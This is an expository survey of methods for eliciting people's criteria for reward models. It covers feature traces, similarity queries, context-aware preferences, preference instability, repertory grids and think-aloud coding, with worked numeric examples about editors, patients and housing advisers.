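Language models have since made it easy to invent examples in text. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 paired comparisons in which the preferred answer depends on the situation. An elicitor could likewise ask a language model to shorten a draft while keeping the finding in the same place. If the editor's choice changes, length is a much more likely explanation than it would be if the two drafts were unrelated. The elicitor should still check that the rewrite has not also changed the tone.

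### When the criterion is not among the features

Suppose the editor dislikes drafts that talk down to readers, but the model's only features are length and the position of the finding. Two drafts that match on both features get the same reward under every weighting, so the model predicts a 50 percent chance of each choice, even if she would always reject the condescending draft. If longer drafts also tend to be more condescending, the model will learn to penalise length instead. Expected information gain doesn't reveal the missing criterion, because it is calculated only over hypotheses the elicitor has already thought of. A comparison in which "shorter" and "answers first" favour different drafts still has a calculated gain of 0.531 bits when neither is her criterion.

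One sign of a missing feature is that the editor repeats her choices reliably but no set of weights predicts them. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure for robots. When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it, the robot estimates how well its current features can explain the correction. It uses the model

P(corrected movement | w, β) ∝ exp(β × reward)

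A high β means people's corrections closely follow the reward, and a β of zero means the corrections look random. If the estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot assumes it lacks a feature and asks the person to teach it that feature.

The person does this with feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, they start with the robot's arm above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The feature should decrease steadily along the way, so every position has a higher value than all later ones. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the main experiments, therefore gives 741 ordered pairs (39 × 38 / 2). A neural network learns to calculate the feature from these pairs. The robot then adds the feature to φ and uses the original correction to update the weights.

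The editor could produce something similar, without having to name what changes, by rewriting a paragraph several times, from the version that bothers her most to the one that bothers her least.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked one. They compared it with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. With every amount of data they tried, the rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true rewards than the network's were. Twelve people who had never used the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's.

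However, the researchers had told these people which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test features people know only implicitly, and that someone might not know how to teach an abstract feature such as comfort. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can teach a criterion they have in mind, but it provides little evidence about tacit criteria.

Later comparisons differ on whether to teach features separately. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to offline reward learning and finds that learning the features first reduces the amount of data needed. But *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a method that learns rewards directly from the robot's states and did better than feature traces whenever a feature was missing,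 even though people gave ten traces for each missing feature. The two results are compatible because the second method could learn from corrections and preferences as well as demonstrations, while the original baseline had only demonstrations. The first experiments may simply have compared feature traces with a weak baseline.

Similarity queries don't require the person to know what is missing. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most alike. They assumed that two movements will seem alike to a person if they match on the features that matter to that person, whatever their other differences. Repertory grids also use sets of three, but they require respondents to put the likeness into words, while *SIRL* needs only the choice.

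A neural network turns each movement into a list of numbers, φ, and training adjusts the network so that similar movements get similar numbers. The distance d between two movements is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. For a movement A, its similar partner P and the odd one out N, the training loss is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero when N is further from A than P is by at least the margin α. Training also uses P in the role of A, because the person chose the two as an unordered pair.

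For example, three drafts might be represented by the numbers 1, 2 and 2.5, with an editor judging the first two to be alike and the margin set to 1. Measured from the first draft, the squared distances are 1 to its partner and 2.25 to the odd one out, so the loss is zero. Measured from the second, they are 1 and 0.25, so the loss is 1 − 0.25 + 1 = 1.75. Training will therefore pull the first two drafts together and push the third away from the second. Once the numbers reflect many such answers, a reward model can learn how to combine them from ordinary pairwise comparisons.

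In a simulated robot task with 2,037 input values and four true features, 1,000 similarity queries produced better features than any alternative method. With 100 queries, the method did no better than chance unless the network had prior training. Networks first trained on preference comparisons often did worse than untrained ones. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned from the preference comparisons to rely on features that happened to accompany the preferred movements. This is a reason to ask people separately what they notice and what they prefer.

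The evidence from people is weaker. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity queries and 100 preference comparisons. The features learned from the similarity answers predicted the true features twice as well as those of an untrained network. They still helped to predict a participant's preferences when the researchers trained the network only on the other nine people's similarity answers. But there were only two true features, and the researchers had explained both at the start. Some participants also found it hard to decide which pair was most alike when one pair was closest on one feature and a different pair was closest on the other. Even if the method picked up a tacit criterion, the criterion would be encoded in a list of unlabelled numbers, so the elicitor could not easily tell the editor what it was.

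The latest work in this line of research returns to named features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, assume that the robot has a list of candidate features but that people have taught some of them badly, perhaps because they were concentrating on others. The robot sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero, and treats those of the poorly taught ones as unknown. Expected information gain then favours pairs that differ on the poorly taught features, because most of the uncertainty is about their weights. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on.

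In simulation, this way of setting the initial weights beat standard active learning by up to 30.8 percent when there were few questions. In a user study, the new initial weights and the explanations each improved the learned rewards, and using both worked better than using either alone. But the calculation assumes that people ignore everything they were not told to look at. If the elicitor asks the editor to focus on length and she rejects a draft for its condescending tone, the method will treat her answer as evidence about length. The method also cannot discover a criterion missing from the list. To find tacit criteria, it is probably better to begin with comparisons that don't tell people what to look for.

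### When the choice depends on something nobody stated

A choice can also mislead when its context is missing. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons used to train language models are not basic. For instance, one explanation of why the sky is blue might be better for a scientist and another for a five-year-old. Annotators who don't know who asked have to imagine a reader, and they may imagine different ones. Pitis and colleagues suggest this as one reason annotators agree on only about 65 percent of comparisons.

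Pooling comparisons from different contexts can hide a criterion. Suppose an editor wants short articles for the front page and long ones for the weekend supplement. If half the comparisons are for each and nobody records which is which, her preferences about length will cancel out. The reward model will give length a weight near zero, even though she considered it every time.

To measure how much context matters, Pitis and colleagues built their dataset so that each pair of answers appears with two contexts that reverse the preference. For example, of two essays on why pineapple belongs on pizza, the first is better for a nutrition class and the second for a business competition. Without the context, a reward model agreed with the correct labels 51.0 percent of the time, which is close to chance, as it must be when every preference also appears in reverse. With the context, the same model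 reached 86.7 percent, and a version trained to use context reached 98.5 percent.

These figures come from synthetic cases that the researchers designed to be easy to judge once the context is known, so they don't show how much context would help with ordinary comparisons. On another test that also required context, the first model improved only from 51.6 to 67.9 percent. A model may therefore fail to use context properly even when it is supplied.

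Pitis and colleagues also prove that the model's error about how much better one answer is can be at most the sum of two parts: the error that would remain if the model were given the true context, and the amount its prediction changes when it infers the wrong one. For the editor, recording where each article will appear takes very little effort and removes the second part, at least for the contexts we think to record. After some of her choices, the elicitor might also ask whether she would have chosen differently for another intended reader or occasion.

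### When people reverse their choices

People don't always make the same choice twice, even when given the same information. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient with facts such as time spent waiting and years of life to be gained. They repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and the facts.

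In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, answers to the uncontroversial pairs were more than 99 percent stable. On the three controversial pairs, 12 to 14 percent of answers went against the person's own usual choice, so even a model that always predicted someone's usual choice would be wrong about one time in eight on those pairs. Of the 52 people, 47 reversed themselves at least once.

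Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people departed from their usual choices. On the controversial pairs, they took a median of 8 seconds when they did so and 6 seconds when they didn't. Their choices were also less stable when the weights inferred from those choices gave the two patients similar scores. This is roughly what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, since a small difference in reward means an uncertain choice.

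Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent. The fitting itself caused much of the disagreement between models of the same person. When the researchers generated artificial choices that always followed a fixed rule, the models fitted to different sessions still agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. An elicitor who infers new weights each week therefore shouldn't assume that every change in the weights reflects a change in the editor.

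*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. People changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse with more time since the training session.

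This is a problem for expected information gain, because trade-offs are what separate the hypotheses. In the earlier example, a conflicting pair was worth 0.531 bits if the editor followed her criterion 90 percent of the time. It is worth 0.416 bits at 86 percent and only 0.189 at 75 percent. The elicitor should estimate her reliability by repeating trade-offs, because repeating only easy pairs would make her seem more reliable than she is. It also helps to look for conflicting pairs in which one draft is much shorter and the other answers much earlier, since each hypothesis then predicts a confident choice.

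Asking people the same question again can show that their answer has changed, but not why. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, some people relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A reward model should reflect the change only if people had worked out what they cared about, but their choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

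Asking people for reasons may change their minds, as the jam experiment suggested. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which four participants changed their opinion of whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents mattered. If the editor reverses a choice, the elicitor could show her both answers and ask which she stands by, then test her explanation on new pairs. The elicitor should keep her original choices on record, because her explanation may describe a criterion she adopted only when asked.

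## Repertory grids

In a repertory grid, the respondent compares examples, names the differences in their own words, and rates every example on each difference. This produces a table of numbers with readable labels, which is close to what the builder of a reward model needs. Comparisons alone show which example a person prefers, but the elicitor still has to work out why. Similarity queries get closer to the reason but record it only as unlabelled numbers.

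### Two-ended distinctions

The clinical psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955). He thought that people, rather like scientists, form expectations about what will happen and revise them when events prove them wrong. To form these expectations, they sort their experience with constructs, which are two-ended distinctions such as "trusting / suspicious". Gaines and Shaw, in *Knowledge Acquisition Tools based on Personal Construct Psychology*, quote his claim that each person has "a finite number of dichotomous constructs".

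Kelly preferred the word "construct" to "concept" because a construct has two poles, and the second is a contrast to the first, not merely its absence. An editor who calls a draft brief may mean brief as opposed to rambling, which is praise, or brief as opposed to thorough, which may be a complaint. A list of criteria that contains only the word "brief" doesn't show which the editor meant.

A construct also applies only to a limited range of things. "Admits doubt / hides doubt" may suit an answer about side effects, but neither pole suits an answer that is just a telephone number. The elicitor should leave such a rating blank, because a middle rating would suggest that the answer admits some doubt.

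Kelly designed the grid for therapy. To get past his clients' defences, he asked them to compare people they knew instead of describing their own outlook. In an example from the George Kelly Society, someone compares themselves with their parents and says that they and their mother trust people, whereas their father always suspects people's motives. The comparison reveals a construct without anyone asking what matters to them in other people. Gaines and Shaw assume that experts, too, find it easier to give examples and tell them apart than to describe how their knowledge is structured.

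### Filling in a grid

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A developer wants to know what she looks for in an answer, and shows her five answers, A to E. The interview goes as follows:

1. The elicitor states the purpose, here to find out what makes an answer to this question useful to her. Gaines and Shaw warn that the purpose can change during an interview without anyone noticing. The patient might begin to judge the answers as advice for her elderly mother, for example.
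2. The elicitor chooses the elements, which are the examples she will compare. They should all be of one kind, and she should know each of them well. They should also range from good to bad.
3. She looks at three elements and says how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Shown A, B and C, she says that A and B answer first.
4. The elicitor asks what C does instead and writes down both poles in her words: "answers first / makes me wait".
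5. She rates all five answers on this construct, from 1 for the left pole to 5 for the right.
6. The elicitor shows her another three elements, called a triad, and repeats the process until she has nothing new to add. With B, C and E, she says that B and E talk to her, while C talks about patients in general. With B, D and E, she says that B and D admit what they are unsure of, while E sounds equally sure throughout.
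7. She rates how much she wants each answer.

Five elements can form ten triads, but ten elements can form 120. With a larger grid, the elicitor has to stop well before showing every triad, perhaps after four or five in a row that bring up nothing new.

The patient's finished grid looks like this:

| Left pole (1) | A | B | C | D | E | Right pole (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers first | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Makes me wait |
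| Talks to me | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Talks about patients in general |
| Says what it is unsure of | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Sounds equally sure throughout |
| Want | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Do not want |

### Comparing rows and columns

If two rows have similar ratings, they may be two descriptions of one criterion. The elicitor can check this with a match score:

match = 100 × (1 − sum of absolute differences / (n(k − 1)))

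Here n is the number of elements and k is the number of points on the scale. The largest possible difference on one element is k − 1, so identical rows score 100 and rows that are as different as possible score 0. The patient's first two rows differ by 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, a total of 3 out of a possible 20, so they match at 85 percent.

This score can be high by chance. If someone filled in two rows at random, with each of the five ratings equally likely, the rows would match at 60 percent on average. With five elements, about 4 percent of random pairs of rows would match at 85 percent or more. A grid with ten constructs has 45 pairs of rows, so we would expect about two matches this high from random ratings alone.

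The score also changes if the elicitor swaps the poles of one construct, as Gaines and Shaw point out. The patient's first and third rows match at 40 percent, but if we put "sounds equally sure throughout" on the left, the third row becomes 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 and the match rises to 70 percent. Which pole goes on the left is arbitrary, so the elicitor should calculate the score both ways.

When two constructs match at 85 percent, the elicitor has reason to ask the patient for an answer that has one quality but not the other. Such an answer might give the verdict in its first line but describe patients in general, or it might be addressed to her but give the verdict later. If she can think of one, she adds it to the grid as a new element, and the grid then shows that the two constructs differ. If she can't, they may be the same construct, or she may never have seen one without the other. The elicitor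 could then have a language model write an answer with only one of the qualities and see how she rates it.

Comparing columns can reveal a missing criterion. On the first three constructs, A and E differ by only one point out of a possible 12, a match of 92 percent. But the patient wants A and doesn't want E. Either the step from 4 to 5 on the third construct matters a great deal to her, or the grid is missing a criterion. The elicitor should ask her what separates the two answers. She might notice that E tells her to skip her blood thinner for a few days, while A tells her to ask her doctor before taking anything. She could then add "leaves my medicines alone / changes my medicines", which had not come up in any triad.

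This is probably the grid's best chance of bringing out a tacit criterion. The elicitor can ask about the conflict between the patient's ratings and her preference, so she doesn't have to search her mind for everything that matters to her.

### Laddering

Constructs differ in how general they are. In *Interactive Knowledge Elicitation*, Shaw describes Kelly's view that constructs form a hierarchy, with evaluations that guide action near the top and ways of classifying experience near the bottom. Dennis Hinkle developed laddering in 1965 to explore these levels. The elicitor asks "why" to move up from a construct and "how" to move down.

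Moving up, the elicitor might ask the patient why she wants the answer first. She says she can't take in anything else until she knows whether she is in danger. Asked why that matters, she says she doesn't want to be frightened for no reason. This value suggests an exception. If she asks out of curiosity how blood thinners work, an answer that starts with background won't frighten her, and she may not mind waiting for the main point.

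To move down, the elicitor asks her how she can tell that an answer is addressed to her. She says that it mentions her blood thinner and tells her what to do about her knee. A program can look for signs like these.

Her answers to "why" explain her own judgement, so they may be plausible inventions of the kind Nisbett and Wilson studied. The elicitor should therefore test the supposed exception by showing her some answers to a question asked out of curiosity. The signs are easier to check, because the elicitor can see whether the answers that mention her blood thinner are the ones she rated 1 or 2 on "talks to me".

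A sign is usually narrower than its construct. An answer can name the patient's medicine and still read like a leaflet. If the reward model gives points for the name alone, the chatbot may learn to insert it everywhere. It is safer to keep the patient's own ratings alongside the signs and use those ratings to find answers that show the sign but lack the quality.

### From ratings to rewards

The first three rows of the grid can become features in a reward model of the form r = w·φ. The last row shows what the model should predict. It can't also be a feature, since the model would then only copy it.

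The patient has rated only five answers, but the reward model has to score thousands, so the rest need ratings from another source. The developer could give a language model both poles of a construct and some of the patient's rated answers, and ask it to rate others in the same way. The developer should then compare the language model's ratings with the patient's on answers the model has not seen. If they disagree about which answers talk to her, the feature does not measure her construct, even though it still has her label.

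The other task is to find the weights, and five elements are far too few for this. Each row of the table below divides 100 points differently among the three constructs. The scores for A to E are weighted averages of the patient's ratings, so she should prefer answers with lower scores. F and G are new answers she has not judged. F begins with the answer but is about patients in general (1, 5, 3), while G is addressed to her but gives the answer later (5, 1, 3).

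| Points for answering first, talking to her, admitting doubt | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 0, 45 | 2.35 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 4.10 |
| 0, 65, 35 | 2.70 | 1.35 | 4.30 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 4.30 | 1.70 |
| 30, 30, 40 | 2.50 | 1.70 | 4.20 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

All three sets of weights rank the original answers in the patient's own order (B, A, D, E, C), so each correctly predicts all ten pairwise comparisons among them. But the first set scores F far above G, the second scores G far above F, and the third scores them equally.

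Using her exact ratings instead of their order doesn't solve the problem. A regression of the last row on the other three has to estimate three weights and a constant from only five numbers. It gives weights of 0.46 for answering first, 0.51 for talking to her and 0.77 for admitting doubt. If she had rated her favourite answer, B, as 2 instead of 1, the weights would be 0.96, −0.14 and 0.83, and talking to her would change from a quality she wants to one she slightly dislikes.

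The high match between the first two rows had already shown that answers like F and G were missing. A small grid can therefore supply candidate features and help identify which comparisons to ask for next, but estimating the weights requires many more choices.

### Programs that conducted the interview

The grid was first used to build AI in the early 1980s. Shaw and Gaines recount in *Expertise and expert systems* that developers of expert systems found it very hard to get specialists' knowledge into a program. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Specialists and programmers often lacked a shared vocabulary, and a grid could record the specialist's own terms.

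Mildred Shaw had already written PLANET, a set of programs that elicited and analysed grids and ran on machines as small as the Apple II. One of them, PEGASUS, conducted the interview by prompting the user for a purpose and a list of elements, presenting triads, collecting ratings and calculating matches during the session. In one session about business records, the user gave similar ratings to selling newspapers from a stand and supplying electricity to a home. PEGASUS displayed the match, 87 percent, and prompted the user for a construct to separate the two. The user typed "supplied one at a time / direct delivery". Later, when two constructs matched at 75 percent, the program prompted the user for a new element that would break the match.

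Shaw tested PEGASUS on a problem whose important distinctions others had already worked out. BIAIT, a method for deciding what records a business needs, uses seven questions about the business's orders, such as whether the customer pays cash or is billed and whether the price is fixed or negotiable. John Sowa, who described the method, remarked that such features seem almost obvious once presented, but may take months or years to find. If people with business experience produced the same distinctions from a list of everyday transactions, that would be good evidence that grids can bring out useful criteria.

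Another PLANET program, SOCIOGRIDS, compared the participants' grids with one built from BIAIT. For each construct in one grid, it found the closest match in the other, then averaged these matches. The closest pair was BIAIT and a businessman. The centre of the resulting network contained BIAIT, two businessmen, an economics student and, to Shaw's surprise, a visual arts student. This student turned out to have spent 25 years as an administrative secretary in an insurance organisation. Shaw concluded that the method "shows promise of being valid".

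The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The network covers eight people, two businessmen and six students. Shaw's plan included accountants, but none of the eight is labelled as one. She looked into the art student's background only after seeing an odd result, and might have found a reason to discount someone else if she had checked theirs. The averages also favour people with long grids, since more constructs give more chances of a close match. Most importantly, Shaw was still analysing which of the seven BIAIT distinctions each person had produced, so these results don't show whether the grids recovered them. Gaines and Shaw also cite a 1983 validation study on accountants and accounting students, but only as part of the history of their tools.

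At Boeing, John Boose independently built the Expertise Transfer System, which interviewed a specialist and turned the resulting grid into rules for an expert system. In *Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise*, Boose (1984) claimed that the system could produce a first prototype in two hours, and could elicit the initial knowledge without knowledge engineers, who normally interviewed the specialist and wrote the rules. We can't tell from the two-hour figure how often a prototype reached the same conclusions as its specialist, or whether two hours of ordinary interviewing would have worked as well.

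Four years later, Shaw, Bradshaw and Gaines, in *Rapid Prototyping Techniques for Expert Systems*, reported that the system had generated hundreds of prototypes, typically in less than two hours each. They were describing tools that they and their colleagues had built, and they gave no accuracy figures or comparison with other ways of interviewing. They said the early tools worked best on small, structured problems where the user selects from a list of possible solutions. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers fits that description fairly well, but writing a good answer does not.

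Boeing's next system, AQUINAS, arranged elements, constructs, experts and situations in hierarchies, so that an expert could break a large problem into smaller grids. It could combine the opinions of several experts into a weighted recommendation and identify the expert whose opinion correlated least with the consensus. Builders of reward models could copy this, since a model trained on everyone's choices at once doesn't show whether one respondent consistently disagreed.

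Expert systems achieved less than their developers had hoped. Shaw and Gaines blame the rules that programs had to translate the grids into, and call the resulting knowledge "static and brittle". Their later program, WebGrid, keeps the knowledge in the grid itself. The expert gives it a test case, corrects the result if it is wrong, and adds the corrected case to the grid. This is a sensible way to find gaps, and a developer could do the same with answers that a reward model scores wrongly. But Shaw and Gaines don't compare WebGrid's accuracy with that of a rule-based system, so they haven't shown that the rules were to blame.

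A brief search in October 2026 found no study that used repertory grids to build a reward model or to elicit criteria for a language model, though such studies may exist under other names. Without them, the direct evidence that grids help build working systems comes from expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, and the tools' developers reported most of it.

### Dependence on the elements

A grid can only reveal differences between the elements in it. If all five answers are polite, no triad will lead the patient to mention politeness, though she might reject a rude answer at once. Gaines and Shaw say that the choice of elements is very important and that collecting a full enough range takes much care.

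The elements also determine how closely the constructs match. The patient's first two rows match at 85 percent, but adding answer F lowers this to 71 percent, and adding both F and G lowers it to 61 percent, about what random ratings would produce. Her constructs have not changed, but the original answers happened to combine the two qualities. Gaines and Shaw accept that their measure depends on the elements, and Kelly held that the relations between constructs change with the context.

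The thesis *The repertory grid* argues that interactions between elements and constructs "radically undermine the grid as a research instrument". For example, a patient may find "sounds equally sure throughout" reassuring in an answer about a standard dose but careless in one about a rare side effect. If the construct means something different to her for each answer, comparing or adding up her ratings makes little sense.

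This is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to describe the structure of someone's mind. It matters less to a developer, who needs only ratings that help predict the patient's judgements of a particular chatbot's answers, and who can draw the elements from those answers. It would still be wise to repeat the interview with a second set of answers from the same chatbot. If the patient produces quite different constructs, the first five answers had too much influence on the result.

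### Using other people's constructs

With most rating forms, respondents get a ready-made list of constructs and supply only the ratings. This saves time, but a respondent may understand the words differently from the person who wrote the list.

Gaines and Shaw describe two geographers who worked closely together. One produced 12 constructs for comparing 11 ways of making maps from spatial data, and both then rated the 11 methods on each construct. Their ratings matched at 90.9 percent on "interval data / nominal data", but at only 47.7 percent on "linear interpolation / non-linear interpolation", which is lower than the average match between random ratings. Both geographers presumably knew the technical meaning of "linear" and still rated the methods differently, so a patient and a developer have little reason to assume, without checking, that they mean the same thing by "talks to me".

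Experts can also give similar ratings on constructs they word differently. One geographer's "mathematically complex / mathematically simple" matched the other's "heavy computing load / no computing load" at 82.3 percent. Gaines and Shaw suggest that the two qualities tend to go together in practice. The elicitor can't tell from the ratings alone whether two people are using different words for the same construct or different constructs that happen to coincide. To find out, the elicitor would have to ask both experts to rate a method that is mathematically complex but quick to compute.

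AQUINAS could fill in a missing rating with one from another expert's grid. This works only if both experts use the construct in the same way, so someone should compare their ratings on shared elements first. A developer who uses one patient's constructs to score answers for all patients should likewise check that the other patients use those constructs in the same way.

Language also limits elicited constructs. *The repertory grid* argues that short labels can't convey everything respondents want to say, and that the method leaves out the richness of figurative language. A patient who says that an answer reads "like a letter from the tax office" probably tells the elicitor more than the label "formal / informal" would. The elicitor can record the whole remark with the answer that prompted it, and a program that rates new answers could use both.

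### Constructs that the interview creates

Most people can name a distinction when asked how two things are alike and a third is different. They may use that distinction every day or have just thought of it. The finished grid doesn't show which, because both kinds produce a label and a row of ratings.

Kelly's theory gives little reason to expect people to have a complete set of constructs before the interview. Gaines and Shaw explain that, for Kelly, psychological space comes into being as people draw distinctions, rather than being there before they place their experiences in it. The grid may therefore help to create the criteria it records, much as questions about price can create a preference.

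New constructs may still be useful. The patient may never have thought about whether answers admit uncertainty, but she may care about it once she notices it. The developer can test a new construct for stability and predictive accuracy like any other criterion, preferably without showing the patient the grid, because seeing the labels might prompt her to be consistent.

The developer could also check whether the same number of constructs from another patient's grid would predict her choices equally well. If so, many patients may share the same constructs, and the developer wouldn't need to interview each of them.

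### Rules with conditions

A standard grid treats every construct as applying to all the elements in the same way, but many criteria are conditional. Gaines and Shaw illustrate this with a grid of 14 people who need advice on contact lenses. For a young client with normal tear production, astigmatism changes the recommendation from soft lenses to hard ones. If the client's tear production is low, the recommendation is no lenses, with or without astigmatism. A weighted sum adds the same amount for astigmatism in both cases, so it can't represent this rule.

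Their program Induct searches a grid for rules and exceptions. It reduced the 14 cases to five rules. The first is to recommend no lenses unless another rule applies. Two give the conditions for hard lenses, and one gives those for soft lenses, with an exception for older, short-sighted clients. Induct calculates the probability that a rule would make at least as many correct predictions by chance, and discards the rule if that probability is too high.

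This check shows that a small grid is weak evidence for a rule. The patient wants two of the five answers, counting ratings of 1 and 2 as wanted. If a rule picks out exactly those two, the probability of getting both predictions right by chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so a program that tries dozens of rules will find several that fit by luck.

Middle ratings also cause trouble. When Shaw tried to derive logical rules from her grids, she found that many elements were mixtures. Some car-hire customers pay cash and others pay by credit card, so "hiring out a car" gets a rating between the two poles, and the grid doesn't record which customers do which. She planned to have the program ask about such ratings and let the user describe the element in more detail. With chatbot answers, the elicitor could split a mixed element into parts. If one paragraph of an answer states doubts openly and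 the next is falsely confident, the patient can rate the two paragraphs separately.

The patient may also want neither pole of some constructs. She may prefer a 3 on "short / long", for example, but a single weight can only reward shorter answers or longer ones. The elicitor can find her preferred ratings by asking her to rate an imaginary ideal answer on every construct. The feature can then be each answer's distance from her ideal.

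Separate grids for separate situations can capture some conditions, as AQUINAS allowed. The patient might complete one grid for urgent questions, one for routine questions and one for questions asked out of curiosity. But with 12 answers and eight constructs, three grids would require 288 ratings. Completing one grid would be less work for her. The elicitor could then fit a rough model, look for answers that she wants much more or much less than the model predicts, and ask her about them to find out when her usual criteria do not apply.

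## Think-aloud protocols and interviews with experts

Respondents filling in a repertory grid describe the examples after comparing them. A think-aloud protocol records what they say while they are deciding, and in interviews, experts discuss difficult past cases. Both methods produce much more text than a grid, and someone then has to identify the criteria in it.

Suppose a housing adviser is rating a chatbot's answers to tenants. When the developer asks for her criteria, she says a good answer is accurate, clear and practical. Her colleagues would all say the same, so the list does little to help anyone choose between two answers that are both fairly clear.

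### Speaking thoughts without explaining them

In a think-aloud session, the elicitor asks the adviser to say whatever passes through her mind as she reads two answers and picks one. She first practises thinking aloud on an unrelated task, such as a multiplication problem. If she goes quiet, the elicitor says only "keep talking", because asking "why do you say that?" would make her justify her reactions, which is a different task from choosing.

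The theory behind this procedure, set out in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), assumes that people can directly report only what is in their short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may work out 7 × 45 = 315 along the way and can report that step, but someone adding 3 to 4 remembers the answer and has no steps to report. As people practise a task, more of its steps become automatic. An adviser with twenty years' experience may reject a bad answer as quickly as she adds 3 to 4, and the recording will contain her "no" but not the criterion behind it.

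Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation:

- At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words. The adviser might repeat a phrase that has caught her attention.
- At Level 2, they put other thoughts into words, such as a mental picture of the tenant opening a letter. This takes a little time but brings in no new information.
- At Level 3, they have to select thoughts or produce new ones. Drivers who must report every hazard they notice have to keep checking their thoughts against that request. An adviser who must give a reason for each reaction has to find one.

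Ericsson and Simon predicted that speaking at Levels 1 and 2 would slow people down slightly without changing the course of their thinking. Speaking at Level 3 could change it, because people would attend to things they normally ignore.

The adviser could also describe her thoughts after choosing, in a retrospective report. This works best straight after a single choice, while some of her thoughts are still in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item in long-term memory takes 8 to 10 seconds of processing, so she may not remember a brief reaction. After fifty pairs, she may confuse one with another. If the elicitor then asks how she generally decides, she may describe how an adviser ought to decide, much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies gave plausible causes for their behaviour.

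The wording of a follow-up question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If the elicitor asks "Did the risk to the tenant matter?", the adviser can say yes without remembering whether she considered it. "Did anything about the tenant's situation matter, and if so what?" is better, but it still hints at what the elicitor expects to hear. The evidence is strongest if she mentions the risk unprompted while choosing.

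### Turning speech into criteria

The elicitor first transcribes the recording word for word, including pauses and false starts. They then split the transcript into segments of about one thought each and give every segment a code from a written list. The elicitor can write this list in advance or draw it up from a first batch of transcripts and apply it to the rest.

In this invented example, a tenant's heating has been off for two weeks and her landlord is ignoring her. Answer A begins with the legislation and, near the end, advises her to keep paying rent. Answer B is short and tells her to write to the landlord today and withhold rent until he repairs the heating. Local law allows tenants to withhold rent under certain conditions.

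| Segment | The adviser's words | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A starts with the Act, then a section number" | Description only |
| 2 | "she won't get through this, she's freezing" | Easy for this tenant to use (against A) |
| 3 | "B, short. Write to him today. Good" | Gives a first step (for B) |
| 4 | "hold back the rent... oh. No" | Rejects B, no reason given |
| 5 | (six seconds of silence) | No code |
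| 6 | "she'd be in arrears by spring, he could have her out" | Protects the tenant from a worse loss (against B) |
| 7 | "A says keep paying. Buried, but it's there" | Protects the tenant from a worse loss (for A); easy to use (against A) |
| 8 | "A, then" | Chooses A |

The adviser's list did not include protecting the tenant from a worse loss. Answer B could be accurate, clear and practical, and the tenant could still lose her home by following it. The adviser found A harder to use and liked B's first step but still chose A, so in this pair the new criterion outweighed clarity and practicality.

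The number of times she mentions a criterion doesn't measure how much weight she gives it. People talk about whatever they are attending to, and a criterion they apply automatically may never come up. The silence in segment 5 could mean that she thought of arrears at once and needed a moment to say so, or that she rejected B on sight and then looked for a reason. The elicitor can show her a version of B that differs only in telling the tenant to keep paying. If she prefers this version, the original advice about rent put her off, though perhaps not for the reason she gave.

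Two people should code some of the transcripts independently. Suppose that, out of 40 segments, both coders apply the "worse loss" code to 8 and neither applies it to 26, while each applies it alone to 3. They agree on 85 percent. But each coder used the code on 11 segments, and two people applying it at random at that rate would agree 60 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62

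A kappa of 1 means the coders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. If they often disagree, the code's definition is probably too vague for a reward model to use either.

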